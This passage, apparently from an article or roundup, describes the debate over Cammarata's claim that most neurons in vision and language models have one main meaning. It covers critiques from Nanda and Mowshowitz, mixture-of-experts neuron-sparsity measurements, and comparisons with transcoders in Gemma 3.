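He argues that some neurons seem to mix concepts because they grow by generalising. For example, a neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He reinterprets a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V-shaped contours. That neuron is in the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. After he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons were.

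The claim drew strong praise and strong criticism. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look mixed. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he also cautions that understanding some of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture of it.

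Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers the work solid but some of the reactions overblown. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata took part in had interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The newer figure comes from a different and much larger model. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This is still a large increase, but it reflects both better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood.

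The comparison with transcoders depends heavily on the standard. Neuron 5039 in Gemma 3 4B responds to "red", "transparent" and "visibility", which someone could group under a heading such as visual appearance. By Cammarata's standard, it might have one main function with offshoots, and its response to "redirect" would come from the spelling. A researcher who wants to detect or suppress "red" still needs something that separates it from "transparent", as the TopK transcoder's latents did.

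In November, Cammarata's colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which tested a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs and uses only a few of them on each token. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but argues that the choice of test prompts matters, because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

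Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in the selected experts on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They left one additional, always-on expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss to measure the share of neurons that 23 open models need on each token. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have many more neurons in total.

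At 21.5%, a layer of Gemma 3 27B, which has 21,504 neurons, would need to keep about 4,600 on an average token. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoder two-thirds of the way through that model uses about 41 latents, though it doesn't have to meet the same limit on loss. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend 64 neurons per layer, which is close to the transcoder's number, but their good KL results at that level depend on the trained linear map.
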